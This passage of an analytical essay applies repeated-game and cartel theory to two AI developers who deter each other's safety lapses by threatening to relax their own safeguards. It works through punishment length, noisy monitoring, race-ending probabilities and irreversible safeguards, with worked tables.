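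Even if B fears disaster, A's threat to relax its safeguards may not deter it. In *Racing to Ruin*, only the more advanced firm's technology creates danger. If AI risk likewise depends only on the more advanced model, and that model is B's, A's relaxation adds nothing to the risk B has already created by lapsing. The threat deters B more if the risks of separate models add up, as they would if each model could escape its developer's control.

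Greater shared danger does not always strengthen the threat, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can use a grim trigger, under which both race forever after either breaks restraint. Up to a certain level of risk, permanent racing is the worst credible outcome for either firm, and the threat of it sustains restraint whenever firms do better under permanent restraint than under permanent racing. Above that level the threat is not credible, because a firm would gain by pausing for a while if its rival kept racing. The firms can still hold back because they fear the disaster itself.

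A rival that dismisses the risk of disaster has the least to lose from punishment. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, mutual unsafe play is worse than mutual safety only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. Mutual safety yields 59 points. A player who puts the chance of disaster at 30% expects 47.6 points from mutual unsafe play and so has reason to fear it, but one who puts it at 5% expects 64.6 and would prefer it.

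### When severity has a ceiling

Suppose that lost business accounts for 0.8 of B's quarterly loss of 2, and the expected cost of accidents for the other 1.2. If B dismisses the accidents, its ℓ is only 0.8. With g still at 2 and δ at 0.8, the shortest phase that deters it grows from two quarters to five. (B's gain from lapsing would probably be higher too, since it would also dismiss the risk from its own lapse.) The formula for the minimum length gives these figures:

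| B's loss per quarter of punishment (ℓ) | Shortest phase that deters (g = 2, δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 quarters |
| 1 | 4 quarters |
| 0.8 | 5 quarters |
| 0.6 | 9 quarters |
| 0.5 | permanent only |
| 0.4 | never |

At ℓ = 0.4 even permanent relaxation fails, because a loss of 0.4 every quarter forever has a present value of only 1.6, less than the 2 that B gains. The required phase lengthens quickly towards the bottom of the table, so a developer that slightly overestimates its rival's losses may choose a phase that is years too short.

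The ceiling on punishment can also be lower if customers who signed up with B during its head start stay after A has caught up. A developer may also limit its own relaxation, as OpenAI does by promising to remain more protective than the rival.

Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2012), in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability*, study the same problem for cartels. Abreu's single-period punishment assumes that a firm's losses have no floor, so one period can be as severe as necessary. They think most later work overlooked this assumption. In practice, limited demand, investors or regulators may put a floor under losses. Firms can then punish for longer, but they discount the later periods, and in most cases the cartel needs more patient members than it would without the floor. A finite phase can still work as well as any longer one, provided that firms can push profits below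 those of ordinary competition. Two developers who can punish each other only by mutual lapse can't push payoffs that low, so making the punishment permanent still helps them a little.

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite a natural experiment from Quebec, where the provincial government set a minimum retail price for gasoline after a price war drove some independent retailers to close. Gagné and colleagues found in 2006 that later price wars were milder but lasted longer, and that average margins hardly changed. In that market, the longer duration of price wars seems to have made up almost completely for their reduced severity.

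### Who pays for severity

For the developers, two quarters at ℓ = 2 and five quarters at ℓ = 0.8 add up to the same loss of 4 before discounting, but the danger to the public may differ greatly. If ℓ is low only because B cares little about accidents, A has to relax fully for five quarters instead of two, and the danger lasts two and a half times as long. If ℓ is low because A has kept some of its safeguards, the longer phase is safer only if each quarter of partial relaxation carries less than 40% of the danger of a quarter of full relaxation.

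Which safeguards A drops therefore matters as much as how many. Each can be judged by comparing the business B loses with the danger A adds. Shortening a delay before release can win customers from B straight away. Weakening the protection of A's model weights takes hardly any business from B, and a thief who copied the weights could use the model against anybody.

Threatening B with a greater risk of accidents is a very harmful way to deter it, because the public could bear most of the losses. Gan's model omits losses outside the labs. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also care only about their own profits, although the two economists note that firms that took social losses into account would find restraint easier. Suppose A and B would each bear 5% of the damage from an accident and everyone else would bear 90%. Each unit that A adds to B's expected accident losses would then add 18 units to the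 public's.

A could instead punish B without relaxing its own safeguards. Audits alone are not a punishment. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties, so a company that fails an audit faces no penalty under it. Fudenberg and Koh mention two much harsher proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. This would leave the safeguards in place but risk a much wider conflict.

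Xiao, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Repeated Games With Intervention*, offer a gentler model from communication networks, where users who send too much data slow the network for everybody. They add a device that monitors users and can lower their payoffs but never raise them. The device follows a programmed rule and has no payoffs of its own, so it needs no incentive to punish. The more it can lower users' payoffs, the less patient they have to be for cooperation to last.

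The same trade-off applies to A and B. If an outside body could impose a penalty of 2.5 on B in the quarter after a lapse, that alone would deter B at δ = 0.8, and A could keep all its safeguards. A weaker body that could take only 1 per quarter from B, on top of what B loses from A's relaxation, would still help. It would raise ℓ to 3 and lower the threshold for grim trigger from 0.5 to 0.4. A cloud provider might play this role by cutting a lapser's computing power, or a group of developers might do so by no longer sharing security information with the lapser. Unlike the device, both would have interests of their own, since the cloud provider would lose revenue and the group would lose whatever B had been telling it about new attacks.

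## Theory: punishment when lapses are hard to see

So far A has learned of every lapse for certain, if sometimes late. Real safeguards are much harder to see from outside. A can probe B's public model and read its announcements, but it can't watch B's internal monitoring or inspect how B protects its weights. If B releases a model early, it may have cut its testing short, or the testing may have gone well. A will therefore sometimes punish B when it hasn't lapsed and sometimes miss a lapse.

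### Green and Porter's cartel

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members choose their output in secret. Each firm sees only its own output and the market price, and demand varies randomly. A low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that demand fell.

The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then resume the cartel's output whatever prices did in the meantime. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if, at the agreed output, the profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

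In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every price war is a response to weak demand. The firms know this, because each can work out that its rivals have no reason to cheat, but they start the price war anyway. If they let a low price pass because nobody had cheated, overproducing would go unpunished and every firm would gain by doing it.

Green and Porter thought that nobody ever has to carry out the threat in Friedman's model only because the model assumes certainty. In their own model, price wars are part of how a healthy cartel works. They drew a lesson from this for regulators, who had tended to see a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel was falling apart and that they need not intervene. Likewise, if A and B dropped their safeguards for nine months and then restored them, their agreement might be working as designed, but observers would probably report that it had collapsed.

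Green and Porter expected their model to fit few industries, though they thought it fitted American rail freight in the 1880s. For the model to fit, an industry must be stable, its firms must be unable to single out one member for punishment, and the signal they watch must be public but unreliable. AI development is not stable, but relaxing safeguards resembles a price war because it hits every rival at once. The analogy is weakest on the public signal, since a cartel's members all see the same price, whereas A may have evidence about B that nobody else can check.

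### The cost of false alarms

Assume for now that A and B see the same signal. After a quarter in which both comply, it raises an alarm with probability p, the false-alarm rate. After a quarter in which one of them lapses, it raises an alarm with probability q, the detection rate. After an alarm, both relax their safeguards for k quarters and then reinstate them.

Let W be the value of the agreement to B at the start of a normal quarter, over and above what B would get from permanent mutual lapse. B earns the extra ℓ this quarter. Next quarter it is either still in a normal quarter or at the start of a punishment phase, during which it earns nothing extra until W comes back k quarters later:

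W = ℓ + δ(1 − p)W + δp·δ^k·W.

Write z = 1 − δ^k, the share of a permanent punishment that a phase of k quarters delivers. Then

W = ℓ/(1 − δ + δpz).

An alarm costs B δzW, and a lapse raises the chance of an alarm by q − p. B complies if the gain from lapsing is no larger than the product of the two:

g ≤ δ(q − p)zℓ/(1 − δ + δpz).

Green and Porter's formula for the value of a cartel has the same form. With p = 0 and q = 1, the condition reduces to the one for perfect monitoring.

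The false-alarm rate appears twice, because false alarms weaken the threat in two ways. B may be punished even if it complies, so complying protects it less. The agreement is also worth less to B if it keeps breaking down, so B has less to lose.

The table below uses δ = 0.9 and g = ℓ = 2 as before, with a false-alarm rate of 5% per quarter and a detection rate of 60%. A phase deters if the expected loss in the second column is at least 2. The third column gives the share of the gains from cooperation that the developers keep after accounting for punishments triggered by false alarms. The last column gives the expected number of quarters without safeguards over ten years.

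| Length of punishment | B's expected loss from lapsing | Share of gains kept | Relaxed quarters in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.95 | fails to deter | – |
| 2 quarters | 1.73 | fails to deter | – |
| 3 quarters | 2.39 | 89% | 5 |
| 4 quarters | 2.95 | 87% | 6 |
| Permanent | 6.83 | 69% | 23 |

Poor visibility lengthens the punishment needed by only one quarter, from the two that were enough when A saw everything to three. It weakens the case for grim trigger much more, because making the punishment permanent now does harm even when the threat works. Under grim trigger, a false alarm ends the safeguards for good after five years on average, with an 87% chance of this happening within ten years. With the three-quarter phase, the safeguards are off for about one quarter in eight for as long as the agreement lasts.

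If the signal is poor enough, no length of punishment can deter lapses. Even when developers are extremely patient, q/p must exceed 1 + g/ℓ, so with g = ℓ an alarm must be more than twice as likely after a lapse as after compliance. In that case, if p were 30% and q were 60%, grim trigger would fail at every discount factor.

### The case for rare, long punishments

The comparison above holds the signal fixed, which favours the short phase. In practice, A chooses how much evidence it needs before punishing. Requiring more evidence makes false alarms rarer, so A can tolerate a longer punishment.

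Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, let the cartel choose both the trigger price and the length of the price war. According to a 1992 survey by David Pearce, excerpted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), it is often best to make the price war permanent. This result applies to arrangements in which all firms behave alike, a price below the trigger starts a return to ordinary competition, and cooperation resumes after a set time, if ever. Since Pearce says only "often", a finite price war can still be best in some cases.

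Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1984), in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring*, dropped the restriction to trigger strategies and looked for the best equilibria in which firms behave alike and do not randomise, in a class of games that includes Green and Porter's. The best such equilibrium needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. After each period of cooperation, the firms either continue with the best equilibrium or switch to the worst one, depending on the price. A punishment milder than the worst equilibrium is not worth using, because it must be triggered more often to deter cheating equally well, and the additional prices that trigger it are weaker evidence of cheating.

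In a cartel, the worst equilibrium need not be permanent, because a later price can trigger a return to cooperation. For A and B, the worst equilibrium is permanent mutual lapse, because neither can do anything worse to the other than drop its safeguards. The result therefore favours grim trigger for them, provided that the strength of the evidence can vary by small degrees.

The formula shows why. False alarms cost each developer δpzW per quarter. If the punishment is just severe enough to deter, δ(q − p)zW equals g, and the cost becomes

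g/(q/p − 1).

The result depends on how much more likely an alarm is after a lapse than after compliance, not on the length of the punishment. A should therefore set the most demanding standard of evidence at which some punishment still deters, and that standard requires the harshest punishment available.

To see how much this helps, suppose A reduces each quarter's evidence about B to a single score. The score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 if B complied or 1.9 if it lapsed. Setting the alarm at 1.64 gives the rates used above. Stricter standards give the following results, with the shortest phase that deters in each case.

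| Score that sets off an alarm | False alarms per quarter | Detection per quarter | Shortest phase that deters | Share of gains kept | Relaxed quarters in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 60% | 3 quarters | 89% | 5.0 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 33% | 5 quarters | 96% | 1.8 |
| 3.00 | 0.14% | 14% | 18 quarters | 99% | 0.7 |
| 3.11 | 0.09% | 11% | permanent | 99% | 0.7 |

On these assumptions, a rare, permanent punishment is better for both the developers and the public than a frequent, short one. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the stricter standard of evidence. A five-quarter phase achieves 96% of it, and extending the phase from 18 quarters to permanent adds about 0.2 percentage points.

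The bottom rows also depend on the far tail of the bell curve. They assume that an innocent B looks this guilty about once in 270 years, a rate nobody could establish by watching a few companies for a few years. A forged leak or a careless auditor could make false alarms much more common. Grim trigger keeps more of the gains than the first row's punishment phase of three quarters only if its false-alarm rate stays below about 1.4% per quarter, or one false alarm in 18 years. If all forty quarters of a decade count equally, the limit is about 0.7% per quarter.

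A strict standard has another drawback if lapses happen despite the threat. If A had an 11% chance of responding each quarter, and B lapsed and never restored its safeguards, B would run without them for more than two years on average before A responded. A would then drop its own safeguards permanently.

In Porter's paper, a cartel can also reduce its need for punishment by restricting output less. Its best output is generally higher than the output that maximises joint profit in any single period. By giving up a little profit in normal times, the firms reduce the temptation to cheat and so need fewer or shorter price wars. The best output rises or stays the same as demand becomes noisier or the number of firms grows.

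The same approach can work for safeguards. Suppose A and B agree on slightly laxer safeguards that cut the payoff from mutual compliance from 3 to 2.95 and the gain from lapsing from 2 to 1.65. At the original 5% and 60%, two quarters of punishment are enough. The developers do very slightly better, and they spend about 9% of quarters without safeguards, down from 13%. Whether the public benefits depends on how much protection it loses under the laxer standard in the other quarters.

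### Checking more often can make things worse

Learning of lapses sooner always helped A under perfect monitoring, but under noisy monitoring the benefit depends on whether A gets more information or only checks more often. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring but must be analysed separately when monitoring is imperfect: a lower interest rate, shorter periods during which each side's actions stay fixed, and faster reporting of the information that has built up.

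Suppose that, in the bell-curve example, A reviews the same stream of evidence every week instead of every quarter, and both developers can change their safeguards weekly. A week of lapsing moves the score by only about 0.53 standard deviations, because the noise shrinks less than the signal over a shorter period, so A has to act on much weaker evidence at each review. With the best standard for permanent punishment in each case, the developers keep 99% of the gains under quarterly reviews, 94% under monthly ones and 69% under weekly ones. Under daily reviews, no standard deters a lapse.

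Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove a stronger result for two firms that sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to produce. If noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can react to it quickly, they cannot collude at all, even if they can pay each other or treat each other differently.

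A could review its evidence only once a quarter, even if it collects evidence more often. This works in the example because B's choice is fixed for the whole quarter. If B can adjust weekly, it can track the evidence and lapse when the score so far makes punishment unlikely. The exception for sudden events also matters, since a whistleblower's documents or an audit that finds the filters switched off would settle at once whether B had lapsed. For safeguards, a few inspections that give clear answers are probably more useful than a steady flow of weak clues.

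### Testing before punishing

A could use statistical tests to decide when the evidence is strong enough, as players do in *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's game, players agree to randomise among actions with certain probabilities. Everybody sees the actions but not the probabilities, so a player who has changed the probabilities looks for a while like one whose actions differ from the agreed mix by chance. The players keep testing whether each player's record fits the agreed probabilities. When a test fails, all of them punish permanently.

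Their first design keeps a running score for each player, starting at 1. After every round, it multiplies the score by how often the player has chosen the action just taken, divided by how often the player was supposed to choose it. The score tends to stay low if the player sticks to the agreement and grow otherwise. Two players who will accept a 5% chance of ever punishing by mistake set the alarm at 40. By Ville's inequality, an honest player's score then has at most a 2.5% chance of reaching 40, however long the game lasts. This is a much stronger guarantee than a false-alarm rate of 5% per quarter.

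A could use a similar test if B promised, for example, that its filters would block 98% of a standard set of attack prompts. Each prompt A sent would add evidence. Under the paper's theorem, permanent punishment is sure to deter if the test catches a lapse within about six quarters on average, given the payoffs of A and B, δ = 0.9 and a 5% lifetime risk of error.

But the guarantee covers only a player who departs from the agreement in the same way throughout. If B kept excellent filters for two years and then weakened them, its good record would make the score take longer to reach 40. For the same reason, the design is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. It also takes longer to catch small departures, and longer still if the players insist on fewer mistakes.

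The second design divides the game into batches of rounds and tests each batch separately, so good behaviour in earlier batches doesn't count. It is approximately subgame-perfect and works against any kind of departure, but it has no lifetime limit on errors. Capitaine and colleagues prove that if cooperation involves real randomisation and the test isn't too lenient, a mistaken punishment eventually happens with certainty. On average it comes late enough that patient players lose little, but Capitaine and colleagues concede that this may be unacceptable to players who dislike risk or care about fairness. For A and B, it would mean that a permanent relaxation eventually happens even if neither lapses.

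The paper's method also requires very long batches, about 1.1 million rounds each for two players with two actions each and a tolerance of a tenth of the payoff range. That length is sufficient for the proof, and a practical test could surely use fewer rounds. But A could not learn much from any test that yields one observation per quarter for a few dozen quarters, so it would need something it can sample often, such as a public model's answers. It could not test B's internal monitoring or weight security that way.

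Both designs use permanent punishment, so they don't show whether a finite phase would do better. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found that learning algorithms in a market like Green and Porter's arrived at finite price wars without being told to collude. These price wars were harsh at first and then faded.

### When the punisher gains from an accusation

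All of this assumes that A wants to judge correctly whether B has lapsed. But A earns 5 instead of 3 if it lapses alone, and a commitment that lets it relax after B's lapse gives it an excuse to do so. If only A can see the evidence, it can falsely claim that B has lapsed.

Whether A gains from a false accusation depends on how soon B also relaxes. If B relaxes at the same moment, A's payoff falls from 3 to 1, so the accusation only hurts A. In that case A is more likely to make the opposite mistake and overlook a real lapse, because punishing it would lower A's own payoff. If B needs a quarter to notice, A gains 2 in that quarter, and then both sides relax for the rest of the phase. At δ = 0.9, A ends up 0.2 ahead with a two-quarter phase, 1.4 behind with a three-quarter phase, and 16 behind under grim trigger. A longer punishment does more to discourage false accusations here because the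 accuser suffers it too.

An end date helps when A profits in every quarter of relaxation. B might be unable to respond, for example because a law requires its safeguards or because it promised to keep them unconditionally. A then gains 2 per quarter while its safeguards are relaxed, which is worth 20 in present value if the relaxation is permanent and 6.9 if it ends after four quarters. Alternatively, A may have pulled so far ahead that it now prefers a race without safeguards to mutual compliance. Under grim trigger, a single accusation would release such a developer from its commitment permanently.

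With an end date, A has to accuse B again each time a phase runs out. Suppose people believe a false accusation half the time, and a failed one ruins A's credibility for good. If A profits by 2 per quarter, the scheme is worth 10 to A under grim trigger and about 5.1 with four-quarter phases. The end date roughly halves the profit, but A still expects to gain from a false accusation.

An end date also doesn't settle who decides whether a lapse took place. Suppose A sincerely believes that B lapsed, but B knows that it did not. B then sees A's relaxation as a lapse and starts its own punishment phase a quarter later. When A's phase ends, B's safeguards are still relaxed, and A may count that as a new lapse. Two developers who both follow a four-quarter rule exactly could go on like this indefinitely. They can avoid it only if they count the phase from a single date that both accept, which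 requires a public signal or a third party whose finding binds them both.

Ending the phase also doesn't undo its effects. Customers who moved to A may stay, and if A's weights leaked while its security was down, restoring the security would not retrieve them. A developer that expects to keep most of its gains may think even a short phase is worth lying for. Requiring A to publish its evidence and wait before relaxing would reduce that temptation, but would also slow its response to a real lapse.

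## Theory: a race that may end soon

So far A and B have faced the same payoff table every quarter, with no known final quarter. AI development may not work that way. The rivalry could end before a punishment has hurt B much, and a lapse could give B a lead that outlasts any punishment. Some safeguards also can't be restored once a developer has dropped them.

### The chance that the race ends

Suppose B would have a discount factor of 0.97 per quarter if the rivalry were sure to continue, which corresponds to a return of about 13% a year. Let h be the chance each quarter that the rivalry ends, after which neither developer can gain or lose anything from the agreement. Then

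δ = 0.97(1 − h).

Putting this δ into the formula for the shortest phase that deters gives the following lengths, in quarters.

| Chance of ending per quarter (h) | Chance the race lasts another year | δ | g = ℓ | g = 2ℓ | g = 3ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0.87 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 41% | 0.78 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 30% | 24% | 0.68 | 2 | 8 | never |
| 40% | 13% | 0.58 | 3 | never | never |
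| 45% | 9% | 0.53 | 4 | never | never |
| 50% | 6% | 0.49 | never | never | never |

When the gain from lapsing equals one quarter's loss, deterrence can work even if the race is likely to end soon. Two quarters of punishment are enough until h, the chance that the race ends in a given quarter, reaches 36%. Grim trigger works up to 48%, where the race has a 93% chance of ending within a year. If the gain is three times as large, even grim trigger fails above 23%. Slow detection also weakens deterrence. If the gain equals one quarter's loss but A takes a year to respond, grim trigger fails once h passes 13%.

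Some current forecasts fall in that range. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines sharply on November 10, 2026, mainly because the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At a constant rate over the remaining four and a half quarters, that is 9–21% per quarter. If such AI ended the rivalry, the shortest phase would still be two quarters with g = ℓ, but five to nine quarters with g = 3ℓ.

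They also expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, but their methods give widely different dates. One extrapolation points to mid-2028 and another to July 2027. If treated as medians, these dates imply about a 10% and a 23% chance of arrival per quarter. When they keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. That implies close to 50% per quarter, a rate at which grim trigger is close to failing.

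Such numbers can change quickly. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's forecasts barely changed in August, when Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029, or about 7% per quarter. Three months later, all of them thought 2027 likely.

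Deterrence depends on what B expects, which A has to guess. These milestones also don't necessarily end the rivalry. It ends when A's relaxation can no longer hurt B, whether because of a decisive lead, a disaster, or a government that takes decisions about safeguards away from both companies. B might still be selling to the same customers after AI has replaced human researchers, in which case the figures above overstate h.

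### An end that both can see coming

Deterrence is much weaker when the developers know when the race will end than when they are uncertain, because cooperation unravels from the last round back to the first. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that this happens whenever the one-shot game has a single Nash equilibrium. A law that makes safeguards compulsory from a published date could therefore undermine a voluntary agreement before then, if nothing else restrains the two developers.

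Games with more than one equilibrium can avoid this unravelling. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proved a folk theorem for games with a known end. Under weak conditions, a long enough game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose average payoffs come close to any feasible outcome that gives players more than their minmax payoffs. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) explains that the construction relies on each player getting different payoffs in two Nash equilibria of the one-shot game. The players can finish on the better equilibrium if everyone has followed the plan and on the worse one if somebody hasn't. Both endings are credible, since each is an equilibrium.

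The payoff table for A and B has only one equilibrium, but fear of disaster could create a second. Suppose the race lasts exactly ten quarters, and in the last two the models are so dangerous that lapsing alone brings 2.5 instead of 5. Mutual compliance and mutual lapse are then both equilibria in those quarters. If B lapses in the eighth quarter, it gains 2, then loses 2 in each of the last two if mutual lapse follows. B therefore complies if δ is at least 0.618, as under a two-quarter phase in an endless game, and the same threat deters lapses in all the earlier quarters.

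A rising chance that the race will end can have the same effect as a known end date. Suppose both developers know that from the first quarter of 2028 on, h will be too high for any punishment to deter a lapse. Both will then lapse in that quarter whatever happened before. This means a lapse in the previous quarter would go unpunished, so they lapse then too, and the agreement unravels back to the present. It can survive if neither developer knows when h will become too high.

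### A lapse that wins a lasting lead

In the examples so far, B's advantage disappeared as soon as A relaxed. But B might keep the customers it won, or use the extra income to train a better model. Let m be what B gains from its head start in every later quarter, during the punishment and after it. The condition for a phase of k quarters becomes

g + mδ/(1 − δ) ≤ ℓδ(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ).

If the punishment is permanent, δ^k drops out, and this reduces to

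g ≤ (ℓ − m)δ/(1 − δ).

When m is at least ℓ, the right-hand side is zero or negative. No punishment of any length then deters B, however patient it is, because the lead makes up for everything A can take away. When m is smaller than ℓ, the required phase grows quickly as m rises. The figures here use g = ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.9.

| Lasting gain per quarter (m) | Shortest phase that deters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 quarters |
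| 0.5 | 5 quarters |
| 1 | 9 quarters |
| 1.5 | 19 quarters |
| 1.8 | never |

A lasting lead also breaks the rule that a phase which deters one rival deters every more patient one. With m = 0.5, a four-quarter phase deters B at δ = 0.8 but not at δ = 0.9, because a more patient B puts more weight on the decades of extra profit that follow the year of punishment. A can no longer choose k by considering only the least patient rival it thinks plausible, and grim trigger regains some of the advantage it lost in the endless game.

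A lapse might even win B the race outright, after which B could no longer be punished. Let w be the chance of this, and P the value to B of winning. At δ = 0.9, permanent mutual compliance is worth 30 to B and permanent punishment is worth 10. Grim trigger then deters B only if w(P − 10) is at most 17.8. If P is 100, B lapses once w exceeds 20%. If P is 1,000, a 2% chance is enough.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, combines the prize and the ending in one model. Each round, two countries choose between normal development and accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risk. In any round, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks, may arrive and end the game. The first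 country to get it receives more than the other, and if either accelerated, both lose an amount c because of the greater risk. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns each round.

Let Δ be how much a country raises its expected prize by accelerating alone, if AGI arrives in that round. With the payoffs of A and B as the ordinary returns, the report's condition for grim trigger becomes

hΔ + 4(1 − h) < c + 2(1 − h)/h.

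If c is zero, grim trigger withstands a Δ of up to 144 when h is 10%. The limit falls to 24 at 20%, and to about 6, or two quarters' profit under mutual compliance, at 30%. When AGI is near, B has fewer future quarters to lose, and this quarter's lapse is more likely to decide who wins. A shared risk raises the limit substantially, from 24 to 74 when h is 20% and c is 10.

Abraham and colleagues assume that h never changes and that both countries see the same payoffs. They leave a rising chance of AGI to future work, which is probably the most important omission here.

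### A threat that depends on the gap

The threat to race also hurts B only if A can catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states whose knowledge of AI accumulates. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may bring a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefiting the winner and harming the loser in every later period.

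The leader and the laggard can avoid a race with a deal. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. A grim trigger enforces the deal: if either side breaches it, they race and never return to the deal.

In Stafford and Trager's main example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. At three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it stops sharing. They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when everyday AI advances are moderately valuable and transformative AI matters a lot. When they cut the loser's cost from 4 to 1 per period, the deal failed at every gap because the leader no longer gained enough from avoiding a race to share.

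They don't consider a finite punishment, but one may not work well under their numbers. While both states race, each makes a discovery with probability 0.4 per period, so the gap changes in 48% of periods. Ignoring the chance that one state wins first, a gap of two is still two after four periods of racing only about 28% of the time. Otherwise, one of the two no longer wants the old deal back when the punishment ends. A and B could have the same problem if a year without safeguards left one of them far ahead.

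Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can research in secret. The deal still holds in some cases, such as when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do great harm, because hidden research is expensive and an accident would expose it. Paying the laggard to stay out often works less well than sharing technology, because the gap widens until the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal.

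### Safeguards that cannot come back

A promise to reinstate safeguards after k quarters is credible only to the extent that A can keep it. The table sorts the main safeguards by what A can restore at the end date.

| What A relaxes | What returns on the end date | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Filtering of new requests | Help that attackers have already received |
| Monitoring | Oversight of new activity | Anything a model did while nobody was watching |
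| Delay before release | The delay for the next model | The head start of a model already on sale |
| Weight security | Protection of weights nobody has copied | Control over stolen copies |
| Keeping weights private | Privacy for future models | Control over weights already published |
| Limits on training | Limits on the next training run | The capabilities already trained, and the knowledge of how to train them |

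Filters, monitoring and release delays can mostly be restored, but the harm done in the meantime can't be undone. Anyone who holds a copy of published or stolen weights can remove the filters and run the model for as long as it's useful. A trained capability is only partly reversible. A can lock the model away, but it can't unlearn how it built the model, and its rivals know what is possible.

Suppose relaxed security gives thieves a 5% chance per quarter of copying A's weights. The chance of theft is then 10% over a two-quarter phase, 19% over four quarters, and 87% over ten years of grim trigger. A shorter phase therefore makes theft much less likely, but a theft that does happen is permanent. The danger may be growing. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon builds AI that can replace its researchers, China could probably steal the method used to train it and possibly the weights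 as well.

When the race ends also matters, because the most dangerous model may arrive while the safeguards are down. If h is 20%, the race ends during a two-quarter phase with probability 36% and during a four-quarter phase with probability 59%. Under grim trigger, it is certain to end with the safeguards off. In a short race, the public therefore has a stronger reason to prefer a brief phase, even where the two rules deter B equally well. At this value of h, automatic reinstatement after a year would probably never happen.

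A developer that wants its punishment phase to end should relax only the safeguards in the first three rows, and leave weight security and limits on training in place. Keeping weight security weakens deterrence only a little, because relaxing it would win A hardly any customers. Keeping the limits on training may weaken deterrence more, because a stronger rival model is what B has most reason to fear. A also has to decide what happens if B's lapse is irreversible. If B published its weights, it can never return to its earlier compliance, so a clause that ends the punishment only when B does so would make the punishment permanent, as a grim trigger does.

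### Commitments with sanctions attached

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues study races in which sanctions slow the violator down without relaxing the punisher's own safeguards. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams that need about 100 rounds of safe development to reach a prize of 10,000. Skipping precautions saves a cost and makes a team 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may then wipe out all it has earned. The market pays only 4 per round, so most of the potential payoff comes from the prize.

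With these numbers, both teams do better skipping precautions if the chance of disaster is below 33%, and precautions win out on their own above 78%. Between those values, the teams face a dilemma. At 50%, two safe teams each earn an average of 51 per round, two unsafe teams each earn 38.5, and an unsafe team facing a safe one earns 76. That makes g about twice ℓ.

In this model, teams can first agree to be safe. If one of them breaks the agreement, the other team or an outside institution can cut its speed. Han and colleagues found that punishing only teams that broke an agreement produced more safety in the dilemma range than punishing every unsafe team. It also left teams free to take risks where risk-taking was better for everyone, while punishing every unsafe team suppressed that useful risk-taking. A sanction can decide the race by making the violator slower than the punisher. If it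 cuts the violator's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, a punisher who gives up 0.3 of its own speed still moves at 0.7.

One strategy in the model resembles a safeguard-matching commitment, since it plays safe if the other team signs and unsafe if that team refuses. But each team behaves the same way throughout the race, and teams copy successful strategies rather than looking ahead, so the model can't show how long a sanction should last. It also assumes that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, which leaves out harm to the public.

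A sanction that slows B down must arrive in time. In *Both eyes open* (2023), which uses the same kind of race, a regulator slows the unsafe firms it catches, but the effect on who finishes first is uncertain. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that arranges deals between labs to share computing power and data, for a fee that covers the added risk. Labs that bypass the broker lose access to future deals. Like grim trigger, this threat works only while labs have enough future deals to lose, and according to the paper, the broker must start before progress becomes too rapid.

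### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

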